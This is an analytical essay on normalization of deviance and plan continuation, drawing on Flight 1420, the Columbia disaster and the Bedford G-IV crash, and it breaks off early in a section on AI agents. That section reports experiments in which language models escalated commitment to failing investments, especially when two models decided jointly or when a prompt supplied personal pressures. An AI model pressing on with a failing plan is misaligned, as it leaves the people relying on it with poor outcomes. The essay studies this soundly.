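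The true risk rises over four steps, from 0.5% to 1%, 2.5% and 4%. The operator starts with the right estimate, but at each later step corrects only half the gap:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (true risk − old estimate).

| Step | True risk | Operator's estimate | Right decision | Operator's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | 1% | 0.75% | Continue | Continue |
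| 3 | 2.5% | 1.63% | Stop | Continue |
| 4 | 4% | 2.81% | Stop | Stop |

The operator goes through step 3 at a risk of 2.5% while believing it is about 1.6%. To stop on time, the operator would have needed to correct about 70% of the gap at each step. A sudden change can be easier to handle. If the risk had jumped straight from 0.5% to 4%, the same operator would have estimated it at 2.25% and stopped at once.

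The threshold stays at 2% throughout, unlike NASA's standard for the O-rings. Only the estimate is wrong, so a colleague who knew the true risk could have pointed out the error at step 3 using the operator's own standard. The half-correction represents failures to read the situation or judge its risk. An operator who knew the risk was 2.5% and continued because stopping was expensive would have made a different mistake, which was deciding to continue.

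In a real operation, nobody can look up the true risk. One step can also matter a great deal, because stopping often gets harder and more dangerous the longer the operator waits.

### Flight 1420, minute by minute

The pilots of American Airlines Flight 1420 had reported for duty in Chicago that morning, and Little Rock was to be their third landing of the day. Bad weather had delayed the aircraft they were due to fly from Dallas/Fort Worth. They had to leave by 11:16 p.m. to stay within the airline's limit on duty time, so the first officer telephoned the dispatcher and suggested finding another aircraft or cancelling the flight. The airline found another aircraft, and they left 2 hours and 12 minutes late.

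At 10:54 p.m. the dispatcher sent a message suggesting that the crew hurry to beat the thunderstorms. The flight had enough fuel to circle and wait, or divert to Nashville or back to Dallas. But the first officer later told the NTSB that there was "no discussion of delaying or diverting the landing". From then on, the crew treated the storm mainly as a reason to go faster. At 11:25 the captain said they had to "get over there quick", and the first officer said he did not like the lightning.

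At 11:34 the tower controller reported a thunderstorm northwest of the airport, with gusts of 44 knots. The pilots thought it was about 15 miles away and that they had some time. Two minutes later they discussed how strong a crosswind American allowed for landing. The captain first gave the dry-runway limit, 30 knots, and then the wet-runway limit, 20. The first officer thought the wet limit was 25 and took out the manual, but the captain signalled him to put it away. The captain was right about the wet limit, but the manual also set lower limits for poor visibility, which neither pilot mentioned. The limit was 15 knots if pilots could see less than 4,000 feet along the runway, and 10 knots if they could see less than 1,800 feet.

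At 11:39 the first officer told the controller that the storm was a little farther off than the controller had thought. According to weather records, heavy rain had already begun at the airport about a minute earlier. The controller then gave the first windshear alert, which listed the wind at three places around the field. Dismukes counts nine pieces of information in the alert, more than the roughly seven a person can hold in working memory. The crew asked to land in the opposite direction so they would have a headwind. This was a sensible response to the alert, but the new route pointed the aircraft away from the airport. The aircraft's weather radar could only scan forward, so for about seven minutes the crew could not use it to see where the storm was in relation to the runway.

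At 11:42 the controller said that a second part of the storm was apparently moving through. The first officer suggested a short approach to save time. The captain could not quite see the runway, so he agreed on condition that the first officer could. Two minutes later cloud hid the airport. They switched to an instrument approach, in which radio beams guide the aircraft to the runway, and accepted a tight turn that left them less time to prepare.

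Just before 11:47, as the controller reported heavy rain and visibility of less than a mile, the captain said, "Aw, we're goin' right into this." The next wind report was 30 knots from 350 degrees, gusting to 45. The NTSB calculated that this meant a steady crosswind of 23 knots, and 34 in the gusts. The crosswind limit was now 15 knots, because visibility along the runway had fallen to 3,000 feet. But the first officer read the wind direction back as 030 degrees, which would have put the crosswind below 10 knots, and the controller did not catch the mistake. The captain then said that they could not land with visibility of 3,000 feet. The first officer told him, correctly, that the approach required only 2,400, and he answered, "okay, fine." They did not discuss the crosswind limit, which the reported wind exceeded.

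At 11:47:53 a second windshear alert gave the wind as 32 knots from 350 degrees, gusting to 45. Neither pilot acknowledged it, though the captain added 20 knots to the approach speed. The NTSB concluded that the crew should have recognised at this point that the approach could not continue. Nineteen seconds later the reported visibility fell to 1,600 feet, which lowered the crosswind limit to 10 knots. Federal rules still allowed a crew already on final approach to descend to 200 feet before deciding whether it could see well enough to land. The captain responded to the new visibility report by saying that they were established on final approach.

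The first officer noticed at 11:49 that they had not set the flaps for landing. Ten seconds later the captain called the approach "a can of worms". At about 400 feet the aircraft began to drift to the right. By his own account, the first officer said "go around", but not very loudly. He looked to see whether the captain had heard, saw that he was intent on flying, and thought the captain was doing a good job. Near 200 feet the captain said he could not see, and three seconds later he said he could. Two warnings of excessive descent rate sounded in the last 70 feet, and the aircraft touched down at 160 knots.

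Until about 11:47, the crew's main problem was probably misreading the situation. The NTSB accepted that both pilots might still have believed they could beat the storm, since the first officer could see the runway as they turned towards it. This explanation works less well after the second alert, when they had the correct wind and had heard about the rain. Dismukes observes that the pilots discussed whether it was legal to land but never whether to continue the approach, an omission they were by then too busy to notice.

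Stopping had also become more dangerous. At 11:39, the airline would have lost time and fuel if the crew had stopped. By the last seconds, as Dismukes notes, the aircraft would have been in the middle of a thunderstorm whether it landed or went around. The crew could still have gone around, and the published route would have taken them east. A microburst, a violent downdraught with gusts of up to 76 knots, was northwest of the airport and had reached the runway by 11:53.

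In Breaking Travel News' *American Airlines Response To NTSB Conclusions In Flight 1420 Accident*, the airline stressed a different error, the undeployed spoilers, which the NTSB had called the most important single factor in the crew's failure to stop on the runway. This is a good reason to be careful with Flight 1420 as an example of plan continuation, because with the spoilers armed, the same approach might have ended as a near miss that few people heard about. But pressing on made the crew much more likely to forget the spoilers, though it didn't by itself cause them to forget. Arming the spoilers came directly after lowering the landing gear on the checklist, and the crew reached that item just as the second windshear alert arrived. They had also been awake for about 16 hours.

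### What the accident studies found

The 1994 NTSB review that Orasanu and Martin started from covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. Investigators identified 302 crew errors in them and classed 232 as primary. The largest group of primary errors was procedural, with 73 errors such as skipped checklists. Next came 51 errors in tactical decisions, including failures to change course after a signal to do so, and 46 in aircraft handling. The other 70 of the 302 errors were secondary, in which one crew member failed to notice or challenge another's mistake, as the first officer did at Burbank.

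The NTSB also compared six crews that had been awake for more than 13 hours on average with six that had been awake for about five. The tired crews made 40% more errors. The increase was in procedural and decision errors, and they did not handle the aircraft noticeably worse. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Flight 1420. Its pilots could still fly the aircraft, but they left a checklist unfinished and never reconsidered the plan.

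Orasanu and Martin went back to the 25 accidents with tactical decision errors to find what the errors had in common. Martin and colleagues explain that the team examined each one using the model of situation and action. To account for the patterns, Orasanu and Martin proposed four causes: ambiguous cues, underestimated risk, conflict between safety and other goals, and failure to think through the consequences. All four are plausible for Flight 1420, but almost any accident in bad weather will contain some ambiguity and some pressure to arrive on time, so finding these factors in an accident report does little to show that they caused the crew to continue.

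Dismukes, Berman and their colleague Loukopoulos studied 19 accidents by asking how the situation would have looked to other experienced pilots who knew only what the crew knew at each moment. In their Flight Safety Foundation article, Berman and Dismukes conclude that almost all such pilots would have been vulnerable to similar errors. They also cite a Foundation task force that found "press-on-itis", the pilots' word for this behaviour, in 42% of the accidents and incidents it reviewed. Their own study found it at a similar rate, in nine of the 19 accidents.

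Continuing too long was only part of what went wrong in these 19 accidents. According to Dismukes, the crews in 12 of them had just a few seconds to respond to something unexpected. Since crews continued too long in nine, at least two accidents must have involved both problems. A crew can go a long time without reconsidering its plan and then face an emergency that almost nobody could handle in time.

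### How often other crews fly into storms

Researchers need to observe ordinary flights to judge whether the crews in accident studies behaved unusually. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) used radar to track arrivals at the two main Dallas airports during about 63 hours of stormy weather on nine days in 1997. Of some 4,300 arriving aircraft, 1,279 encountered storm cells, for a total of 1,952 encounters. Pilots flew through the cell in 1,310 of these and went around it in 642.

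The difference between heavy storms near the airport and those farther away is striking:

| Distance from the destination airport | Encounters with heavy storms | Flew through | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 25 km | 297 | 266 | 90% |
| Beyond 25 km | 611 | 157 | 26% |

Farther from the airport, pilots mostly avoided intense storms and flew through weaker ones, but close to it they mostly flew through storms of any intensity. By this measure, the crew of Flight 1420 behaved like most crews.

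Pilots were also more likely to fly through a heavy storm if another aircraft had used the same route in the previous ten minutes (56%, compared with 26% otherwise). Beyond 25 km, pilots who had already been flying at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled went through 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the rest. Crews also avoided storms less often after dark. Rhoda and Pawlak found no significant difference between airlines, so one company's culture probably didn't cause the behaviour.

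These figures fit the idea that pilots press on when stopping has serious drawbacks. Near the airport, avoiding a storm often means giving up a place in the landing queue, and crews that avoided storms flew much farther on average. But the radar recorded only where aircraft went, so it can't rule out other explanations. Pilots close to the ground have less room to manoeuvre, and their onboard radar works less well. Following another aircraft can also be reasonable, because its safe passage is evidence that the route is safe, though dangerous windshear can build up in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next.

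Rhoda and Pawlak tested one explanation, that high workload makes pilots press on. If it does, crews that have to make several turns before landing should fly through more storms than crews that come straight in. Within 25 km, 85% of the turning aircraft flew through heavy storms, compared with 88% of the straight-in ones. This is weak evidence against workload as a cause, because there were only 16 straight-in encounters and the rate was high in both groups.

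Recordings from ordinary flights provide a similar comparison for Burbank. Dismukes cites an analysis of 16,000 airline approaches. In about 1% of them, or roughly 160, the aircraft came in too fast or too high and landed without ever becoming stable. Both kinds of data suggest that crews continue far more often than they crash.

### The problem of hindsight

Investigators know how the flight ended, which makes the warnings look clearer to them than they were to the crew. Orasanu and Martin acknowledge this problem. They propose judging a crew by how it decided rather than by what happened next, since a safe landing is poor evidence of a good decision. A crew that never considered an available option has made an error of process whether or not it crashes. But they worked from accident reports, so they could not say whether anyone would have spotted the same errors after a safe landing. They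 suggest looking for the same cues and reasoning in reports of incidents that did not end in an accident.

The objection affects some criticisms of Flight 1420 more than others. The NTSB acknowledged that no single event early in the approach need have made the crew abandon it, but argued that the events together should have made them doubt that they could continue safely. Judging the events together is very hard for two tired pilots hearing one report at a time, though easy for an investigator with a complete transcript. The NTSB seems to have recognised this, since it wrote only that "some" crews would have turned back.

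The crosswind limit is a firmer basis for criticizing the pilots, because the landing would have broken it even if no one had been hurt. In hindsight, we can still misjudge what the pilots knew, because the first officer had misheard the reported wind, but not whether they should have stopped.

Simulator experiments could avoid much of the problem. A researcher can decide in advance when a crew ought to turn back, give every crew the same storm, and count those who turn back as well as those who continue. Changing one thing at a time, such as how gradually the weather worsens or how much a diversion costs, would show which of the proposed causes delays the decision to turn back. The accident reports cannot separate these causes, because they occur together in a real storm.

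Experiments would be much less useful for estimating how often pilots press on in service, or how often doing so kills people. A crew in a simulator is in no danger, has no passengers waiting to get home, and probably expects something to go wrong. Researchers need records of ordinary flights to find out how common the behaviour is, and even 16,000 approaches are too few to measure the risk of an event as rare as an airline crash.

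## Accidents that contain both, and how to tell them apart

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the crash of a business jet at Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2014 each involved both normalization of deviance and plan continuation. Over many earlier flights, people had grown used to something that the rules did not allow. On the last flight, they had a warning and carried on. Investigators had records of the earlier flights and the last, so we can ask how much each failure contributed.

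### How foam strikes became a maintenance matter

The shuttle's external fuel tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen so cold that ice would have formed on bare metal, broken off during launch and damaged the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. A layer of foam prevented the ice, but pieces of foam broke off too. NASA's original requirements allowed no debris from the tank, and engineers designed the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight falling an inch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris had nevertheless damaged the orbiter on every flight. After the first flight, in April 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known this would happen.

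Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two wedges of foam, shaped by hand, where the tank joined the orbiter. In June 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the left ramp. NASA recorded it as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that a particular group had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The orbiter's managers repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly. The paperwork for the next flight contained nothing about keeping the foam on the tank.

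In 1990 NASA's reviewers began to treat foam debris as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job between flights. Two years later a 26-by-10-inch piece of the left ramp caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the problem as an "accepted flight risk", while another closed it as "not considered a flight or safety issue". NASA defined an accepted risk as a real threat that it understood, could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur, whereas a problem that was not a safety-of-flight issue posed no threat. Foam loss hardly fitted either definition, since photographs showed it on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images. By 1993 reviewers were closing foam anomalies on the grounds that the damage was "in-family", or within past experience.

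After a flight in November 1997, inspectors counted 308 hits on the orbiter, enough for NASA to call the damage "out-of-family". Engineers tried fixes over the next nine missions, and NASA closed the anomaly once shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which was about what it had been before. NASA was measuring success against the damage it was used to, although the requirement for no debris still stood.

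On 7 October 2002, during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis, a piece of the left bipod ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches hit one of the boosters and left a dent 3 inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. A meeting chaired by shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore decided against this. It gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause, but did not require the project to finish it before the next launch. The action was first due on 5 December, more than three weeks after that launch was scheduled, and the due date later slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

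On 31 October the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, told the next flight's readiness review that the tank was safe to fly with "no new concerns (and no added risk)". He argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the ramp's design had not changed and that experienced workers applied the foam. But the design had changed. The Board also pointed out that even if the probability of foam loss had not increased, it had not decreased.

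NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance that the ramp foam would stay on at 99%. The office left out three earlier losses and included the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam. The Board later counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable images, or about 10%. Over the two flights that NASA had decided to make before it had an answer, the chance of at least one loss was about 2% by the safety office's figure and 19% by the Board's. NASA knew of only four of the seven losses in October, since two had not been discovered and one happened later, on Columbia's final flight. Those four alone would have put the chance over two flights at about 11%.

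After NASA's head of safety questioned Smelser's argument, the reviewers agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". They thereby acknowledged that foam could do harm, but nobody changed the tank. Columbia's readiness review documents contained no discussion of the October strike, because the rules required one only for formal anomalies.

NASA was also under production pressure. It had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. A long delay to the November flight would have put that date at risk and kept the station's crew in orbit beyond a 180-day limit. Senior managers denied there was undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported the workforce. The Board found only that the schedule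 "may have begun to influence" particular decisions.

### Columbia's last flight

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after lift-off, foam from the external tank's left bipod ramp struck the shuttle's left wing. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next morning. They had never seen such a large piece strike so late in a launch, and no camera showed clearly where it had hit, so their chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, to look into getting military images of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for imagery during the flight and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. NASA's managers declined to ask for the pictures.

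By Friday afternoon, the second day of the flight, the managers had agreed that the strike posed no safety issue and that work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend, although nobody had yet begun an analysis.

Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They used Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers had validated it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 1,200. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which could have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in small-scale tests and did not include the tile's stronger bottom layer.

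The front edge of the wing was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. The engineers assessed these panels with a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted that impacts at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not go through because foam is less dense than ice. The engineers had now doubted two alarming calculations, each for a plausible reason. Neither reason had been tested at anything like this size, and managers never received a full account of the uncertainty.

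The engineers wanted pictures to resolve the question. On Sunday, 19 January, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, e-mailed to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, but nobody replied. On Tuesday, the contractor's manager Bob White asked what it would take to get images from the ground.

The mission management team also met that morning. It was supposed to meet every day but met only five times in the 16-day flight. Its chair, Linda Ham, said of the strike that "it's not really a factor during the flight", since there was not much anyone could do about it. She was also helping to manage the next launch, so she was more interested in whether October's reasons for flying had been good. Later that morning she reread them and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review without challenging the argument.

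Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Board described a rescue and repair scenario that might have saved them. It also found that enough information was available during the flight to determine the foam's effect on the tiles and panels (quoted in Spaceflight Now). The engineers' methods might still have failed to determine it. More capable impact models existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them for this use.

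### Bedford, 31 May 2014

A Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway and caught fire during takeoff from Hanscom Field in Bedford, killing all seven people aboard. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) traces the accident to the pilots' failure to release the gust lock, which holds the rudder, ailerons and elevators still to prevent wind damage while the aircraft is parked. The pilots should also have moved each control through its full range after starting the engines, which would have revealed the mistake. Flight data showed that they had not done a complete control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

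The two men had flown the G-IV for its owners for about seven years, and in 2014 they had flown every hour of its operation together. One of them, the company's chief pilot, was responsible for enforcing the rules he was breaking. The company's manual required checklists and warned that pilots who ignored procedures could lose their jobs. Outside auditors approved the company's safety system in 2010 and 2012, but in 2012 they observed no flights because none were scheduled.

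The NTSB thinks "procedural drift" likely played a part. Pilots who repeat a check for years without finding a fault come to value it less, and skipping it can become their normal practice. Unlike a burnt O-ring, a skipped control check left no damage to inspect after a flight, so the pilots had no reminder after a safe takeoff that they had taken a risk.

Times in the table are in seconds after the pilot flying first said that the lock was on. A paved overrun extended 1,020 feet past the end of the runway.

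| Time | Speed (knots) | Runway left (feet) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −26 s | 9 | 6,811 | The pilots release the brakes and add power |
| −17 s | 44 | 6,442 | The pilot flying engages the autothrottle after the throttle levers stick |
| −13 s | 65 | 6,113 | He remarks that he could not push them any further |
| −9 s | 90 | 5,495 | His colleague calls 80 knots |
| 0 s | 129 | 3,898 | He says that the lock is on |
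| +6 s | 150 | 2,532 | One pilot cuts hydraulic pressure to the controls |
| +10 s | 162 | 1,373 | They start to brake |
| +14 s | 156 | 326 | They reduce power |
| +15 s | 151 | 0 | The aircraft leaves the runway |

Gulfstream had designed the gust lock to limit the throttle levers to 6 degrees, too little for the aircraft to gather speed. On nine G-IVs that investigators measured after the accident, the levers could move about 18 to 24 degrees with the lock on. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the system from drawings, without a functional test. If the lock had worked as intended, the pilots would probably have noticed it was on before the aircraft gathered speed, and few people would have heard about their missed checks.

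The throttle levers stopped at about half their usual range. The pilot flying switched on the autothrottle, which pushed them further, probably by breaking a pin in the lock handle. The NTSB called it "extremely imprudent" to continue after such a restriction. When the pilot flying remarked on the levers, the other pilot did not answer and went on calling out speeds. According to their training materials, they should have abandoned the takeoff if the control column had not moved by 80 knots. The column had not moved by then, and neither pilot seems to have noticed.

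After identifying the lock, the pilot flying mentioned it six more times in 13 seconds. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft could have stopped on the pavement if the crew had braked and cut power together within about 11 seconds of his first comment. They braked after 10 seconds but left the power on for another four seconds. Meanwhile, one of them tried cutting the hydraulic pressure, which some G-IV pilots did to free a stuck gust lock on the ground. At 150 knots, the air pressed so hard on the elevator that releasing the lock would have taken about 189 pounds of force, more than a pilot was likely to manage.

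After the accident, the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how often other crews skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covered 143,756 flights made from 2013 to 2015. It reported that 15% began with only a partial check and 2% without a full, valid one. If the two groups do not overlap, crews fell short on at most about 17% of flights, which is far below the Bedford pilots' 98% but still amounts to some 24,000 flights in three years.

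### How one failure makes the other more dangerous

Accepting a problem once can make people less alarmed when it recurs. NASA's managers had agreed in October that foam loss was no reason to stop flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that anyone who called the January strike a danger to the crew would have contradicted a consensus that many of those involved had helped reach. A log entry on 20 January described the foam as similar in size to the piece from October. This made the strike look familiar, even though the October piece had hit a booster and the January piece had hit a wing.

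The strike still alarmed the photo analysts and some engineers, and the slow response to it mattered. Managers put off the work over a weekend, and Rocha's e-mail went unanswered. The engineers needed pictures to show that the wing might be damaged, but managers who thought the wing was safe saw little reason to request them. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch, when they had to prove that the seals would fail.

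The pilot flying at Bedford knew the locked controls were a problem as soon as he recognised them, so years of skipped checks had not made locked controls seem acceptable to him. But because the crew had skipped the check, he found out at 129 knots instead of several minutes earlier beside the terminal, where a 14-second delay would have done no harm.

A small calculation shows how the failures combine. Suppose that a warning sign grows by one unit a minute during an operation. A crew becomes alarmed when it reaches their standard and then takes some time to act, so

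stopping time = standard + delay.

After minute 8, stopping can no longer prevent an accident.

| Standard | Delay | Crew becomes alarmed | Crew stops | In time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 minute | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 minutes | Minute 3 | Minute 7 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 minute | Minute 6 | Minute 7 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 minutes | Minute 6 | Minute 10 | No |

A loose standard and a slow response can each be survivable alone but not together. The numbers are invented, and real warnings rarely grow so steadily. Still, an organization may be able to loosen its standard for years without an accident because its crews react quickly enough to make up for it. In that case, nobody finds out how little time is left until a crew reacts slowly.

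Plan continuation also contributes to normalization of deviance, because an operation that continues and ends well becomes a precedent. Before Columbia's re-entry, managers arranged for photographs of its left wing to be rushed to Houston after landing to help them justify the next launch. If the orbiter had come back with survivable damage, they would probably have had another argument for flying with foam loss. Clear pictures from orbit might instead have given them an argument against it. The Board, quoted in Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, wrote that both shuttle losses had "moments when management definitions of risk might have been reversed", and it listed missing imagery among the reasons they were not.

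### Five tests

Each row of the table gives the result to expect if only one of the failures was at work.

| Test | Normalization of deviance | Plan continuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the standard change between episodes? | Yes. People accept what they would once have stopped for | No. People break a standard that they still hold |
| Would a fresh crew from the same organization also continue? | Yes, because it shares the standard | Probably not, because it has no commitment to the plan |
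| Would a competent outsider also continue? | No, and the outsider would have objected before the episode began | No, but the outsider would have seen nothing wrong at the start |
| What does tolerance grow with? | The number of past episodes that ended safely | Progress through the present episode |
| Did anyone assess the anomaly? | Yes. The group reviewed and accepted it | No. Nobody stopped to consider it |

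The fresh crew, drawn from the same organization, has to take over at the moment of the warning with the same facts, because a crew that had flown from the start might have become just as committed to the plan. If the fresh crew would continue but an outsider would stop, the organization's standard is probably the problem. If both would stop, the people involved were probably too committed to their plan. If both would continue, the evidence may have been too ambiguous, or the risk may have been reasonable.

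Growing tolerance for risk during an episode is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a crew may be right to accept more risk once stopping has become dangerous.

### What the tests show about Columbia

NASA's standard for foam clearly changed between episodes, and the best evidence is its response to an earlier strike, in December 1988. A piece of insulation from a booster hit Atlantis during launch, and the next day Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm. The commander said that Atlantis "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun". Atlantis landed with 707 marks and a missing tile, and a thick aluminium plate under the gap may have saved it. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, so its crew would have needed a spacewalk to inspect the wing. This explains some of the difference in NASA's response in 2003, but not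 why managers declined to ask for pictures taken from the ground.

It is harder to say what a fresh management team would have done. Ham and many of her colleagues had taken part in the October decision, so they were defending their own conclusion as well as NASA's. The photo analysts and engineers were also insiders, but they wanted to look for damage, which suggests that NASA had more than one standard in 2003. But even the engineers relied on the old belief that foam could not break a carbon panel, so new managers might well have accepted it too.

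No outsider assessed the strike during the flight. NASA's engineers in 1981 are a rough substitute because they had not yet grown used to debris, and their reaction to the first flight's damage suggests that an outsider would have objected to flying. A 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback makes this less certain. It estimated the risk of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight and attributed some 40% of that risk to debris, or about 1 in 2,500. An outsider who relied on that figure might have approved the launch. But the figure was an average over all flights and did not cover the carbon panels, so it would have offered little reassurance once a large piece of debris had hit the wing.

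The timing of the managers' judgment points to normalization. They dismissed the danger on the second day, before any analysis and with two weeks of the flight left, so their tolerance cannot have built up as the mission progressed. They also were not overloaded, as the pilots of Flight 1420 were. The changing descriptions of the strike are less clear evidence. Engineers at first classed it as "out-of-family", but within days people were describing it in more familiar terms. Tolerance therefore did grow during the flight, but through comparison with earlier flights.

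Reviewers had formally accepted foam loss in general, but nobody had established what this piece of foam had done to Columbia's wing, so whether NASA had assessed the anomaly depends on which of these we count as the anomaly. Formal acceptance did not guarantee much analysis, either. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, found that safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support".

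On balance, normalization explains more of Columbia than plan continuation does, because managers mostly followed a standard that had already moved. But Ham's remark that little could be done suggests another explanation, which none of the tests would detect. Someone who thinks damage cannot be repaired has little reason to look for it, however dangerous it might be. To tell this apart from normalization, we would need to know whether the managers would have asked for pictures if they had believed a rescue was possible.

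### What the tests show about Bedford

Bedford is easier to divide, because the skipped check and the delayed stop were separate mistakes about ten minutes apart. The written standard for the check never changed. The pilots' own standard probably did, but their record of omitting a complete check before 98% of 175 takeoffs shows a settled habit, not how it developed. The best evidence of change comes from a contract pilot who had flown with the pilot flying two or three times several years earlier. He told the NTSB that his colleague had done a complete control check before each of those flights, although without formally reading the checklist. Either the habit had not yet formed, or the pilot took more care with someone he rarely flew with. Either way, the omission seems to have developed between the two regular pilots.

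The company employed no other pilots, so there was no other crew at the company to compare them with. The NTSB thinks this was part of the problem. Large airlines constantly pair pilots who have never met, which makes it harder for two people to develop their own version of the rules.

The industry survey is the closest available substitute for an outsider's view. Other crews did the full check on at least 83% of flights, which suggests that most would have found the lock before taxiing. But more than half of the survey period came after the accident, when Gulfstream had reminded operators to do the check, so compliance may have improved. The average also cannot show whether most crews skipped the check occasionally or a few nearly always did. If a few did, more crews may have shared the Bedford pilots' habit than the overall figure suggests.

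By these tests, the decision to use the autothrottle looks fairly clearly like plan continuation, although it took only a few seconds. Nobody had come to accept sticking throttle levers as normal, and the pilots had not encountered them on earlier takeoffs in the data. Stopping would have been easy, because the aircraft was moving at 44 knots with more than 6,000 feet of runway ahead.

The delay after the pilot flying recognised the lock is much harder to classify. According to research the NTSB cites, people may need 8 to 10 seconds to respond to a sudden abnormal event, so a fresh crew could have been just as slow. The pilots had also passed their takeoff decision speed two seconds earlier, after which crews normally continue. That rule assumes the aircraft can fly, but it may still have made stopping feel wrong to the pilots in those few seconds. Investigators from the NTSB, Gulfstream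 and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped in time in a simulator, but they knew what was coming. Surprise could explain much of the delay, and the attempt to free the lock could explain most of the rest.

Finally, the last test gives the wrong result for the skipped checks. Nobody ever reviewed them and decided that they were acceptable, which under that test would be evidence of plan continuation, but the habit lasted through 175 takeoffs. The test works best where an organization holds formal reviews and keeps records of them. Two pilots who always fly together may accept a deviation simply by not objecting to it.

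## What an AI agent does within one run and carries to the next

An AI agent works in a loop in which the model reads its instructions and a record of the run so far, chooses an action such as a search or a file edit, receives the result and chooses again. The agent doesn't get tired or have passengers waiting, so if it continues with a failing plan, the cause must lie in the record, the instructions, the model's training or the software around it. Experimenters can change the record and the instructions and repeat the same task hundreds of times, which they could not do with the crew of Flight 1420.

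### Putting more money into a losing division

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. They ran 6,500 trials of a business task that researchers have used on people since the 1970s.

In the first study (2,000 trials), o4-mini played a financial executive. Either it or a predecessor put $10 million into one of two divisions. o4-mini then learned how that division had done over five years and split another $20 million between the two. People invest most in the original division when they chose it themselves and it did badly, but o4-mini invested least in that case. After a bad result, it gave the original division $4.65 million on average if it had made the first choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor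 had. After a good result, it gave about $14 million whoever had made the first choice.

In the second study (2,000 trials), the model advised a vice president who had chosen the first investment alone. It never endorsed a plan to reinvest in the same division after a bad result, and it endorsed one in only 5.6% of trials after a good result. Its refusals after a bad result may therefore reflect a general tendency to reject such plans rather than good judgment.

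In the third study (500 trials), two models exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do after a bad result. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. I would be wary of relying on this gap alone, and the published averages are another reason for caution. The average shares listed for one division are 0.462 and 0.992 in two groups of nearly equal size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but it is listed as 0.487.

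The fourth study (2,000 trials) added personal and professional pressures. The model played a vice president who had championed a failing division for over two decades, held stock options tied to it, feared for his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in over 97% of trials. A prompt can therefore produce escalation, but Barkett and colleagues ran no version without the pressures, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The stock options also gave the vice president a selfish reason to fund the division, whatever he had already spent, and the model may simply have played the character as written.

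Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gives some reason to take that last possibility seriously. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer about the length of a line when the prompt presented the question as a routine task. When the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, the model went along in 83.3% of trials. But Bose found no sunk-cost effect (being more willing to continue because of past spending) in any condition, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. In people, past spending raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) likewise reports that most models differed from people, and from each other, in a game that measures how long players stick with a goal they would do better to abandon.

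So neither o4-mini nor gpt-oss-120B showed the human bias under ordinary conditions. But these were single choices about a described situation, and the models had done no work of their own that they would lose by changing course.

### Searching along a dead end

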